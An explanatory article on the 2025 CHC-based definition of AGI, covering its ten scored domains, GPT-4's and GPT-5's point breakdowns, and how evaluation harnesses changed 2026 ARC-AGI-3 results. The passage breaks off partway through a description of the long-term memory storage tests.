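# Scoring Frontier Models as a Percentage of AGI: The 2025 Definition Based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll Theory

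## The 2025 proposal and the theory of human abilities behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can handle the full range of mental work people do, unlike a chess program or a spam filter, which handles one task. Researchers have used the term since the late 1990s without agreeing on how to tell whether a system qualifies. In October 2025, *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, proposed a definition and a method for scoring systems against it. The paper defines AGI as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". It divides this standard into ten domains worth up to 10 points each and adds the points to give an AGI Score from 0% to 100%.

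*A Definition of AGI* scores two of OpenAI's large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to answer questions and carry out written instructions. GPT-4, released in March 2023, got 27%. GPT-5, released in August 2025, got 57% (58% in the first announcement).

Dan Hendrycks, the lead author, runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. His 32 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University and a long-standing critic of language models. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt are also co-authors. The most important co-author for the method is Kevin McGrew, a psychometrician (a specialist in measuring mental abilities) who spent decades working on the theory that the ten domains come from.

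### Earlier definitions

People who agreed that AGI meant "human-level" AI disagreed about which tasks counted, which humans set the standard and how well a machine had to do, so the same system could qualify under one definition but not another. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine well-known proposals. One required consciousness, for which no accepted test exists. Another required a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million within months, and a third included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Two researchers argued that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI because they could discuss almost anything.

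OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition gained legal weight through the company's partnership with Microsoft, whose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once AGI arrived. The charter's wording is too vague for a contract. According to a December 2024 report in The Information, quoted in Willison's (2026) *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the two companies had agreed in 2023 on a financial criterion. OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit before 2029.

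The criterion did not last long. In October 2025, the same month Hendrycks and his co-authors published their proposal, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and that its revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel had verified one. In April 2026, the companies revised their terms again so that the payments no longer depended on OpenAI's technical progress. Willison thinks this ended the clause.

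Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had taken a different approach, grading systems by performance and by generality, meaning how many kinds of task a system can do at a given standard. Their lowest AI level, "Emerging", is for systems equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" requires at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The comparison group depends on the task, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. To count as Competent AGI, a system must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks. The group rated ChatGPT and its rivals of September 2023 as Emerging AGI because the systems wrote short essays competently but were still weak at mathematics and at getting facts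 right.

A system could easily meet one of these two definitions without meeting the other. A firm could earn $100 billion from a narrow product, and a broadly capable system might earn little if the law kept it off the market. DeepMind's levels avoid that problem because they depend on what a system can do, whether or not anyone deploys it. But they lacked a list of tasks. The group said that its placements were approximate and that unambiguous classification would need a standard benchmark, which did not exist. Hendrycks and his co-authors set out to supply the missing list and took its outline from the study of human intelligence.

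### Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory classifies human mental abilities. It is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, and is based on factor analysis, a statistical technique.

The raw material is a large group of people who have all taken the same collection of short tests. For each pair of tests, the researcher calculates how closely the results go together. Two regularities turn up again and again. People who do well on one mental test tend to do better than average on nearly all the others, and the link is tighter between tests of a similar kind, such as two vocabulary tests. Factor analysis explains such a table of correlations by means of a few unobserved quantities, the factors. In a simple version, a person's standardized result *x* on a test is

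*x* = *a*·*g* + *b*·*F* + *e*

Here *g* is the person's standing on a factor common to all the tests, *F* is their standing on a factor that only similar tests share, and *e* is everything specific to the one test, including luck. The numbers *a* and *b*, called loadings, express how strongly the test depends on each factor. If the factors are independent, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings on *g*, plus the product of their loadings on *F* if they share it. Two tests with loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 on *g* and no other factor in common should correlate at 0.42. If each also has a loading of 0.5 on the same *F*, the correlation should rise to 0.67. The analyst starts with the correlations and finds the loadings that best reproduce them.

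*Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) describes a factor analysis that McGrew and Carroll carried out in May 2003. They analyzed the results of 1,618 people aged 14 to 19 on 46 tests, and found one large general factor and nine narrower ones. In a follow-up analysis completed in 2022, McGrew found that every test depended to some extent on the general factor, with loadings from 0.25 to 0.86. Some tests also depended on a narrower factor. A picture-vocabulary test had a loading of 0.65 on a factor for acquired knowledge, and a test of working out the rule behind a set of examples had a loading of 0.54 on a factor for reasoning. Researchers use judgment in choosing the tests and naming the factors, and Carroll himself regarded factor analysis as a mixture of art and science.

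Many such studies led to a hierarchy of three levels. *Toward a Consensus Model of Cognitive–Reading Achievement Relations Using Meta-Structural Equation Modeling* (Hajovsky, Niileksela and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the current version. The general factor, *g*, is at the top. Below it are 17 broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving new problems without relying on acquired knowledge) and processing speed. At the bottom are more than 80 narrow abilities, each specific enough for a single short test to measure. Horn and Carroll, working in different ways, each arrived at eight to ten broad abilities. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* (Kaufman, 2021) reports that leading experts now see support for perhaps 20. It also notes that three of the 17 in the current model, including touch, remain unconfirmed.

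Horn and Carroll, two of the three psychologists CHC theory is named after, disagreed about the general factor of intelligence, or *g*. Cattell had distinguished fluid intelligence, used on unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, the store of what a person has learned. Horn, his student, extended the pair to a longer list of abilities and denied that a general factor corresponded to anything real in the brain. Carroll reanalyzed 461 data sets for a book published in 1993 and firmly supported *g*. In 1999 Richard Woodcock, a test author who needed a common label for the theory behind two test batteries then in preparation, persuaded Horn and Carroll to accept "CHC". McGrew calls the result an arranged marriage and now recommends speaking of CHC theories, in the plural. The disagreement weakens the 2025 definition less than it may seem to, because the definition's domains come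 from the middle level of the theory, where Horn and Carroll largely agreed. Psychologists' other objections to CHC theory bear more directly on its use for machines.

The theory appealed to Hendrycks and his co-authors largely because it was practical. Publishers of intelligence tests have built on it for decades, and McGrew describes it as the cornerstone of most major tests given one-on-one. In the Woodcock–Johnson tests, a widely used American battery, the score for each broad ability combines two short tests of different narrow abilities. The fluid reasoning score, for instance, combines a test of completing number series with one of forming concepts. The fourth edition of the Wechsler scale for adults was not based on any particular theory, yet Kaufman observes that its four indexes also align well with CHC abilities. Hajovsky and colleagues drew on 1,112 short tests, taken from 137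 batteries, that experts had sorted by broad and narrow ability. The theory thus gives anyone who wants to test a machine on "human cognition" a list of abilities and existing tasks for most of them.

### The ten domains

Hendrycks and his co-authors derived ten domains from this map. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics cover acquired knowledge. Visual and auditory processing make up perception. Reasoning and the three kinds of memory make up what they call the central executive, and speed is the only output domain. The table lists the nearest CHC ability for each domain, with its conventional abbreviation, and the points the authors gave the two models. A score of "9%" for a domain means that the model earned 9 of its 10 points.

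| Domain | What it covers | Nearest CHC broad ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history and culture | Comprehension-knowledge (Gc) | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Recognizing words, understanding documents, composing and correcting text | Reading and writing ability (Grw) | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus | Quantitative knowledge (Gq) | 4 | 10 |
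| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems that no learned routine will settle | Fluid reasoning (Gf) | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating words, sounds and images during a task | Short-term working memory (Gwm) | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping newly learned information for use in later sessions | Learning efficiency, or long-term storage (Gl) | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored knowledge fluently and accurately | Retrieval fluency (Gr) | 4 | 4 |
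| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | Visual processing (Gv) | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognizing and producing speech, judging rhythm and music | Auditory processing (Ga) | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Performing simple tasks quickly | Processing speed (Gs) | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 gained 30 points over its predecessor, including 7 from reasoning and 6 each from mathematics and auditory processing. Scores for speed and the two kinds of long-term memory did not change. Both models scored zero for memory storage, meaning that, in the paper's assessment, neither could retain what a user had taught it from one day to the next. Because two models with the same total can have quite different domain scores, the paper recommends publishing all ten scores, which it calls the cognitive profile, along with the total.

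The domains match CHC abilities closely but not exactly. In CHC theory, retrieval fluency is how quickly and easily a person recalls things. "A Definition of AGI" adds a test for hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, and gives it 4 of the retrieval domain's 10 points. The speed domain includes simple reaction times, which CHC theorists place under a separate ability. Social skill is tested within three domains instead of having its own, with empathy under general knowledge, reading facial expressions under vision, and understanding other people's beliefs under reasoning.

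Older versions of the theory treated long-term storage and retrieval as a single broad ability, and McGrew lists its division into two among the recent revisions. The 2025 definition follows the newer version, so lasting memory is worth a fifth of the total score. If the two abilities were merged and all domains still counted equally, it would be worth a ninth.

In March 2026, DeepMind researchers proposed a different list of abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that there was still no clear framework for measuring such progress, and counted the CHC-based proposal among efforts that miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Their list also has ten categories, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). It treats acquired knowledge as part of memory,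 and speed as something to measure across all the categories. The main difference is that they want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education to take the same tests as the machine, under the same conditions, so that each result becomes a percentile. Hendrycks and colleagues did not base their scores on such a sample. They describe a "well-educated adult" instead, and explain that 100% stands for a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, which a college degree alone would not guarantee.

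### What the definition leaves out

The 2025 definition covers only cognitive abilities. Motor skill and touch earn no points, although CHC theorists have proposed broad abilities for both, because the aim is to assess thinking separately from the quality of a robot's limbs and sensors. A machine could therefore in principle score 100% without being able to do a physical task such as making a bed. DeepMind's 2023 levels of AGI also leave out physical ability. Morris and colleagues thought it made a system more general but did not want to require it.

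The definition also excludes the specialist know-how of a trade or profession. Its standard is what one well-educated person can do, a much lower bar than the combined expertise of all such people. It excludes economic value as well. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the reported $100 billion criterion and respond that the iPhone has earned billions without having general intelligence. They do not present the AGI Score as a forecast of automation or claim that their example questions, which are in English, suit every culture.

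The paper also defines several related concepts to distinguish them from AGI. "Recursive AI" can carry out all of AI research and development without human input, producing markedly better successors. "Replacement AI" does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, making human labor economically obsolete. "Superintelligence," a term taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. The paper also defines narrower kinds of dangerous AI, such as one able to engineer a pandemic or run a sophisticated cyberattack on a power grid.

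The authors expect no fixed order among these, and some may come before AGI and others after it. A system that cannot perceive music and is slow with a mouse would lose points on the AGI Score, but neither weakness would stop it from doing AI research. Recursive AI could therefore arrive while the score was well below 100%.

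## Reasoning, vision, hearing and speed

Reasoning, vision, hearing and speed together are worth 40 of the 100 points. GPT-4 earned 3 of these, all for speed, and GPT-5 earned 20. Each domain's points are divided among smaller abilities. For many of these, Hendrycks and colleagues name a published test and a pass mark, but they usually treat passing as a minimum requirement, so a model that passes can still lose the points if it fails on similar tasks. For other abilities, they give only a few example tasks, and the grader judges the results.

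| Domain | Ability | Points available | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Deduction | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| | Induction | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| | Theory of mind | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| | Planning | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | Adaptation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision | Perception | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| | Making images and videos | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| | Visual reasoning | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| | Spatial scanning | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hearing | Telling speech sounds apart | 1 | 0 | 0 |
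| | Speech recognition | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| | Voice | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| | Rhythm | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Musical judgment | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed | Reading, writing and arithmetic | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | Searching, comparing, reacting and pointing (seven abilities) | 7 | 0 | 0 |

### Reasoning

GPT-5 earned full points for deduction, theory of mind and planning, and GPT-4 earned none. To pass deduction, a model must match the human score of 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles. Theory of mind means working out what other people know or believe. In one example, a shopper picks up a can of Pringles with moldy chips inside and walks to the cashier, and the model is asked whether she is likely to know about the mold. To pass, a model must match human scores on two tests, 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench. Planning requires 90% on each of two tests, one on everyday arrangements such as fitting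 three European cities into a 14-day trip, and the other on stacking blocks in a required order.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, note that GPT-4 struggled with simple logic puzzles, whereas GPT-5 and other "reasoning models" came close to human fluency. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. Adam Khoja co-wrote the definition with 32 others, and his article with the writer Laura Hiscott gives the fullest account of why GPT-4 and GPT-5 lost points.

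Induction, the ability to find the rule behind a set of examples, carries the most weight in this domain. The test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, which psychologists have used since the 1930s. A typical item shows a three-by-three grid of abstract figures with the last one missing. The figures change according to rules along the rows and columns. For example, a triangle might turn 90 degrees from one cell to the next while the number of dots beside it goes up by one. The test-taker must work out the rules and choose the figure that completes the grid.

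Hendrycks and colleagues use two private sets of these problems, which makes it harder for a model to have met them in training. Each set exists in two forms, one with pictures and one that describes the same pictures in words. The verbal and visual forms are worth 2 points each. For each form, the grader finds the model's percentile on both sets, meaning the share of people it outscored, and takes the average, *p*. The points follow from *p*:

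- *p* below 50: no points
- *p* from 50 up to, but not including, 90: 1 point
- *p* of 90 or more: 2 points

A model at the 94th percentile on one verbal set and the 88th on the other averages 91 and earns 2 points. If it reaches only the 30th and 44th percentiles with the pictures, it averages 37 and earns nothing for them, so it gets 2 of the 4 points for induction. Raising an average from the 49th to the 51st percentile would add a point, but raising it further to the 89th would add nothing.

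GPT-5 got 2 of the 4 points. The paper does not give GPT-5's percentiles, but Khoja and Hiscott's account suggests a split like the one in the example. They report that leading models did worse than most people when working from the pictures. With text descriptions of the same problems, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. A model below the human median earns nothing for the visual form, so both of GPT-5's points would have come from the verbal form.

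Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the remaining weakness is probably in perception, not logic. They also cite an engineer's experiment with the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI, a series of abstract reasoning tests. When he enlarged the puzzles without changing their logic, the models did much worse. But an enlarged grid also gives a model more to process, which alone could cause errors, so the gap between the pictures and the text is better evidence for their view. If they are right, the 2 missing induction points largely reflect poor vision, for which GPT-5 also loses points in another domain.

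People's scores on tests like Raven's Progressive Matrices predict their scores on many other mental tests. Hendrycks and colleagues do not assume that this holds for machines. They use the matrices only to measure induction, and they give reasoning the same 10 points as every other domain.

The last reasoning point is for adaptation, measured by the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which neuropsychologists use to assess how flexibly patients think. The cards show figures that differ in color, shape and number. The test-taker has to sort them without being told the rule and learns only whether each choice was right or wrong. Once the test-taker has found the rule, such as "sort by color", it changes without warning, and the test-taker has to notice and find the new one. A model earns the point if it makes fewer than 15 errors in total and has not memorized the test. GPT-5 did not earn it.

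### Vision

The 4 points for perception depend on five tasks: recognizing what an image shows, captioning an image, spotting what is odd or missing in an image, captioning a short video, and spotting what is odd in a video. A model gets 4 points if it is proficient at all five and 2 if it is proficient at only some of them. GPT-5 got 2. One known obstacle to the other 2 points was IntPhys 2, a test from Meta in which models judge whether animated scenes are physically possible. The pass mark is 85%, but according to Khoja and Hiscott the best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance.

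Generating simple images, complicated images and short videos is worth a point each. Examples of complicated images include a horse with eight legs and an amplifier knob with levels from 1 to 11. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that people usually need tools to turn an elaborate mental image into a picture, but think the ability to translate ideas into new images is now an important part of general intelligence. GPT-5 got 2 of the 3 points, presumably for the still images. Other software could already make convincing videos. According to *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, researchers tested Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 3 on more than 18,000 generated videos and found that it could simulate buoyancy and solve mazes without training on either task.

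Visual reasoning is worth 2 points, with no partial credit. To earn them, a model has to score above 80% on each of five tests: SPACE for spatial reasoning, SpatialViz-Bench for mentally rotating and folding objects, CharXiv for reading charts, ERQA for judging how objects should move in physical tasks, and ClockBench for reading analog clocks.

GPT-5 was fairly close to the human average on SPACE. On part of the test, people averaged 88.9%, while GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, scored 43.8%. GPT-5 scored 70.8% when the Center for AI Safety tested it. Khoja and Hiscott took this gain of 27 points in 15 months as a sign that ordinary development would close the rest of the gap.

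Clocks were much harder. ClockBench has 720 questions about 180 clock faces. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports the first results, in which people averaged 89.1% and the best model got 13.3%. An undated leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, shows 32.8% for GPT-5 Chat, the version OpenAI used in ChatGPT. Stanford HAI's 2026 figures are 50.6% for the top model and 90.1% for people. The top model was still about 30 points below the pass mark, so every model in the comparison would have lost both visual reasoning points on ClockBench alone.

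Models have improved a good deal since then. On the *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), run by the computer-vision software company Roboflow, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.3% in November 2026 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored up to 94.0%. The benchmark is not one of the five required tests, so these results would not earn a model the points, but they suggest that the 2025 clock scores are a poor guide to late-2026 models.

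Some people would also fail the visual reasoning requirement. Epoch AI's *SpatialViz-Bench* reports a human average of about 82% on its 1,180 questions, just above the 80% pass mark. Many educated adults presumably score below 80% on at least one of the five tests, so they would get no points for visual reasoning under the definition.

The last point in this domain is for spatial scanning, which covers tasks such as tracing a path through a maze, connecting dots, counting the fingers on a hand and finding Waldo in a crowd. A model must be proficient at all of them to earn the point, and GPT-5 did not earn it. Khoja and Hiscott compare the vision of earlier models to that of a person who sees a picture for a fraction of a second, long enough to recognize the objects in it but not to count them or imagine them rotated. They think newer models see better, but the comparison still fits GPT-5's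 results fairly well, because GPT-5 earned points for recognizing and producing images but none for searching or mentally manipulating them.

### Hearing

GPT-5's best result in this domain was the full 4 points for speech recognition. The measure is the word error rate. To calculate it, a grader compares the model's transcript with the correct text and counts the words it replaced (*S*), left out (*D*) or added (*I*), then divides by the number of words in the correct text (*N*):

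word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

The recordings come from LibriSpeech, a collection of public-domain audiobook readings. A model earns 2 points if its error rate on the clean recordings is below the human rate of 5.83%, or about one mistake in 17 words. It earns the other 2 if its error rate on a harder set is below the human rate of 12.69%, or about one mistake in eight words.

The harder LibriSpeech set is a limited test of the definition's noisy-audio requirement because it contains people reading books aloud. Hendrycks and colleagues describe noisy audio as speech with traffic, pub noise or several people talking. Their examples, which include a scene from the film *Goodfellas*, are closer to that description. The definition does not require a model to understand very strong accents, singing or obscure jargon.

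GPT-5 got 2 of the 3 points for voice. Natural-sounding speech is worth 2 points, and the third is for conversation without long delays or frequent interruptions. There is no numerical pass mark. A grader might ask the model to say, "Wait, you mean the tickets were free this whole time?" and listen for whether it sounds robotic. GPT-5's score would fit speech that sounded natural but came too slowly, although the paper does not break down the score.

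It also scored zero on telling speech sounds apart, rhythm and musical judgment, which are worth one point each. The tasks, which most people find easy, include deciding whether two nonsense words rhyme, repeating a drum pattern and saying which of two notes is higher.

Khoja and Hiscott think the large AI companies gave audio low priority and that known methods would be enough to improve it. They cite Sesame AI, a voice-companion startup whose months-old voice models still far outperformed those of the leading companies. This is a good reason to expect progress on voice. They offer no similar comparison for rhythm or music, so there is less reason to think these would be just as easy to improve.

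### Speed

The speed domain has ten abilities, each worth a point. A model earns the point for an ability if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult. Both models earned points for reading, writing and arithmetic. The suggested reading test measures how soon a model starts to answer after receiving a prompt of 100,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 75,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about five hours to read that much.

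Neither model earned any of the other seven points, which are for searching for a target, comparing items side by side, reacting to one signal, choosing a response to one of several signals, perceiving small differences, judging which of two things is larger or comes first, and moving a mouse pointer. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that several of the tests need images or sound, which GPT-4 could not process and GPT-5 processed slowly.

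The time a model spends reasoning before it answers also counts against it. The domain measures how quickly someone can do simple tasks, which most people would get nearly all right with enough time. An adult can decide whether 5.11 or 5.9 is larger in a second or two, so a model that reasons for ten seconds fails even if its answer is correct. Khoja and Hiscott observed that GPT-5 sometimes used its reasoning mode for tasks that did not need it.

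This does not explain all of GPT-4's losses, because that model had no thinking mode. Some of the example tasks involve only text, such as finding mismatched names in two short lists, and the paper does not explain why GPT-4 was too slow at those. It also does not list how long humans took, so another grader would have to measure those times.

Thinking at length also helps reasoning models solve hard problems, so a setting that raises a model's reasoning score can lower its speed score. Roboflow's November 2026 results show the same trade-off. Gemini 4 Neon got its 94.0% in 27 seconds, while OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 93.6% in about 6 seconds. Both times would be far too long for a test of simple reactions, although Roboflow's questions are harder.

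AI agents have quickly improved at using computers, but the usual tests do not measure the speed required to earn the point for mouse use. Stanford HAI reports that accuracy on OSWorld, which tests how well agents complete tasks on a computer, rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within 6 percentage points of human performance. An agent can complete such a task correctly and still move the pointer more slowly than a person.

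### Where the 30 points came from

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Reasoning, mathematics and hearing accounted for 19 of those points, reading and writing for 4, vision for 4, working memory for 2 and general knowledge for 1.

Hearing (6 points) and vision (4 points) account for a third of the rise. GPT-4 scored zero in both domains because Hendrycks and colleagues treated it as unable to see or hear. The 2 points for working memory also came from tasks that involve images or combine different kinds of input. Without vision and hearing, GPT-4 has 27 of the remaining 80 points (34%) and GPT-5 has 47 (59%). That is still a large improvement, but some of the total rise came from giving the system new kinds of input and output.

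OpenAI added image input, voice conversation and image generation to ChatGPT in the fall of 2023, while GPT-4 was still its most advanced model. If Hendrycks and colleagues had scored that version of ChatGPT, GPT-4 would probably have earned some of the 10 points, and the rise would have been smaller.

### A model or a product

The paper states that GPT-5 answered in "Auto" mode. OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanied the release, describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chooses between them. The router chooses based on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, whether tools are needed and whether the user has asked for careful thought. The score of 57 therefore reflects a combination of models.

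The combination must also have included other parts. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5* lists text and images as input and only text as output, with audio and video "not supported". OpenAI's *GPT-5 Chat* gives the same limits for the version used in ChatGPT. A model with these limits could not transcribe a recording, speak or draw a picture by itself, yet GPT-5 received 6 points for hearing and 2 for making images. Those 8 points most likely came from other models that ChatGPT used for speech and pictures. Without those points, GPT-5 would score 49 at most.

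The same division existed in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's developer guide *Models* stated that all the company's latest models took text and images as input and produced text. Anyone scoring one of them would again have to decide whether to include the company's speech and image software.

There is a reasonable case for scoring the whole product, since that is what people use and the definition is about what an AI can do, whatever its internal design. Human abilities also depend on different parts of the brain working together. But Hendrycks and colleagues don't apply this approach consistently. They allow web search for questions about current affairs but turn it off when testing for hallucinations, to measure how accurately a model recalls what it learned in training. A system can therefore earn points for hearing by using a separate speech model, but not for accurate recall by using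 a separate search engine. One could defend this distinction by arguing that search hides a failure of memory, while a speech model adds a missing ability. Even so, a product's score is hard to compare with a bare model's, and the paper's GPT-4 was close to a bare model.

The results can also depend on which model or reasoning setting the product's router selects. On the ClockBench leaderboard, GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 11.1%. Both are far below the 80% pass mark, so the difference would not change the AGI Score. If a model were near a pass mark, the router's choice could determine whether it gets the points.

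### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The clearest evidence that a model's surroundings can change its score comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional games without instructions. Players must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan their moves. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the test as related to adaptation, the reasoning point that GPT-5 did not get. The score depends on whether a player solves the games and how many actions it uses.

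To play, a language model needs a harness, the software that passes it each position, supplies any tools and keeps information between moves. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports results for two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit its context window.

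The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Across the six reasoning settings, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the model scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than with the standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run ($18,817 versus $26,098).

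OpenAI had explained the likely reason a few weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examined why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarized the record instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

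Constantin notes that many reports, including one in her own publication, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the adapter, while Sol's came from the standard harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over Sol.

Other software can have a similar effect. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 reached that score with the Strands harness, compared with 30.16% with the official one. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code, and the model wrote maze solvers and planning programs for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

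Astra's two scores are useful for different comparisons. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people. Someone taking the card-sorting test remembers which rule they were trying on the previous card, an advantage a model lacks if it loses its reasoning after each move. With the adapter, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize set this human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles.

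A model that can learn unfamiliar games this efficiently would probably earn the adaptation point, although the card-sorting rule changes without warning, whereas ARC Prize describes its games as having fixed, predictable mechanics. ARC Prize regards the result as meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI. As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website had no AGI Score for any model after GPT-5. In September, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that Astra had not yet been tested directly on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 could not fill most of those gaps. According to OpenAI, the model receives each frame of a game as text, so a high score is not evidence that it could now earn the points GPT-5 lost for vision or for Raven's matrices in picture form.

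## Working memory, lasting memory and hallucination

Memory accounts for more than half of the points GPT-5 lost (22 of 43). The three memory domains are worth 30 points in total, of which GPT-4 earned 6 and GPT-5 earned 8.

| Domain | Ability | Points available | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Text | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| | Sound | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| | Images and video | 4 | 0 | 1 |
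| | Combinations of these | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Long-term storage | Associations, preferences and procedures | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| | Stories, films and events | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| | Exact wording, sets and designs | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term retrieval | Fluency | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| | Avoiding hallucination | 4 | 0 | 0 |

### Working memory

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text. In one example, the grader gives the model the sequence "Fleep, Zorp, Glim, Chair" and asks for the nonsense words in alphabetical order. In another, the model starts with the list 10, 20, 30, adds 40 and reverses the result. Hendrycks and colleagues keep these sequences short, and they mention a related benchmark, Michelangelo, that is much harder because its sequences are very long. Since GPT-4 already had full marks on the short ones, GPT-5 could not score higher, and its better grasp of long texts shows up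 in its reading score instead.

Images and video carry 4 points because other domains already test some memory for text and sound. One point is for remembering a set of pictures, and another is for changing a picture as instructed, such as removing a dock and one of several birds from a photograph. A third is for answering questions about a film up to three hours long. One example question is what Ben Kenobi says Darth Vader's midi-chlorian count is in *Star Wars*, and the correct answer is that the film never discusses it.

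The fourth point is for keeping track of one's position in a space. A model might watch a video of a kitchen and then have to work out whether someone standing at the refrigerator and facing the window has the stove to their left, to their right or behind them. To earn the point, it must score above 80% on VSI-Bench and above 90% on MindCube Tiny. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-4o scored 38.8% on MindCube and that GPT-5, released 15 months later, scored 59.7%. GPT-5 was still below both the human average and the 90% pass mark.

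GPT-5 got one of the four points, and the paper does not identify which. GPT-5's MindCube result rules out the navigation point, and OpenAI listed video as an unsupported input, so the point was probably for remembering pictures or editing them.

GPT-5 scored zero on memory for sound, although it earned all 4 points for transcribing speech. The memory tasks include deciding whether two sequences of tones are the same, recognizing a voice from an earlier set, and repeating a sentence in a deeper voice as a question. A transcript preserves the words but not the pitch or the speaker's voice. If ChatGPT passed only a transcript to its main model, that would explain the gap, although the paper does not give a reason.

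The remaining 2 points are for combining different kinds of input. One is for remembering which picture went with which word, and the other is for the dual n-back test, in which the model follows a stream of images and a stream of sounds at once and reports whenever the current item in either stream matches the one two steps earlier. The pass mark is 85%. GPT-5 earned one of these points, probably the one for pictures and words, since it scored zero for sound.

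### How the storage tests work

The storage tests measure whether a model retains information after the conversation in which it received it. Hendrycks and colleagues require the grader to test recall in a new session, so that the model cannot look back at earlier messages, and to turn off external tools such as internet search. Between the two sessions, the model goes through "48 hours' worth of experiences" or, for some tasks, a week's worth.

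The test of set recall, worth one point, has the clearest scoring. It goes like this:

1. The grader shows the model a set of 10 to 20 words. Suppose there are 20.
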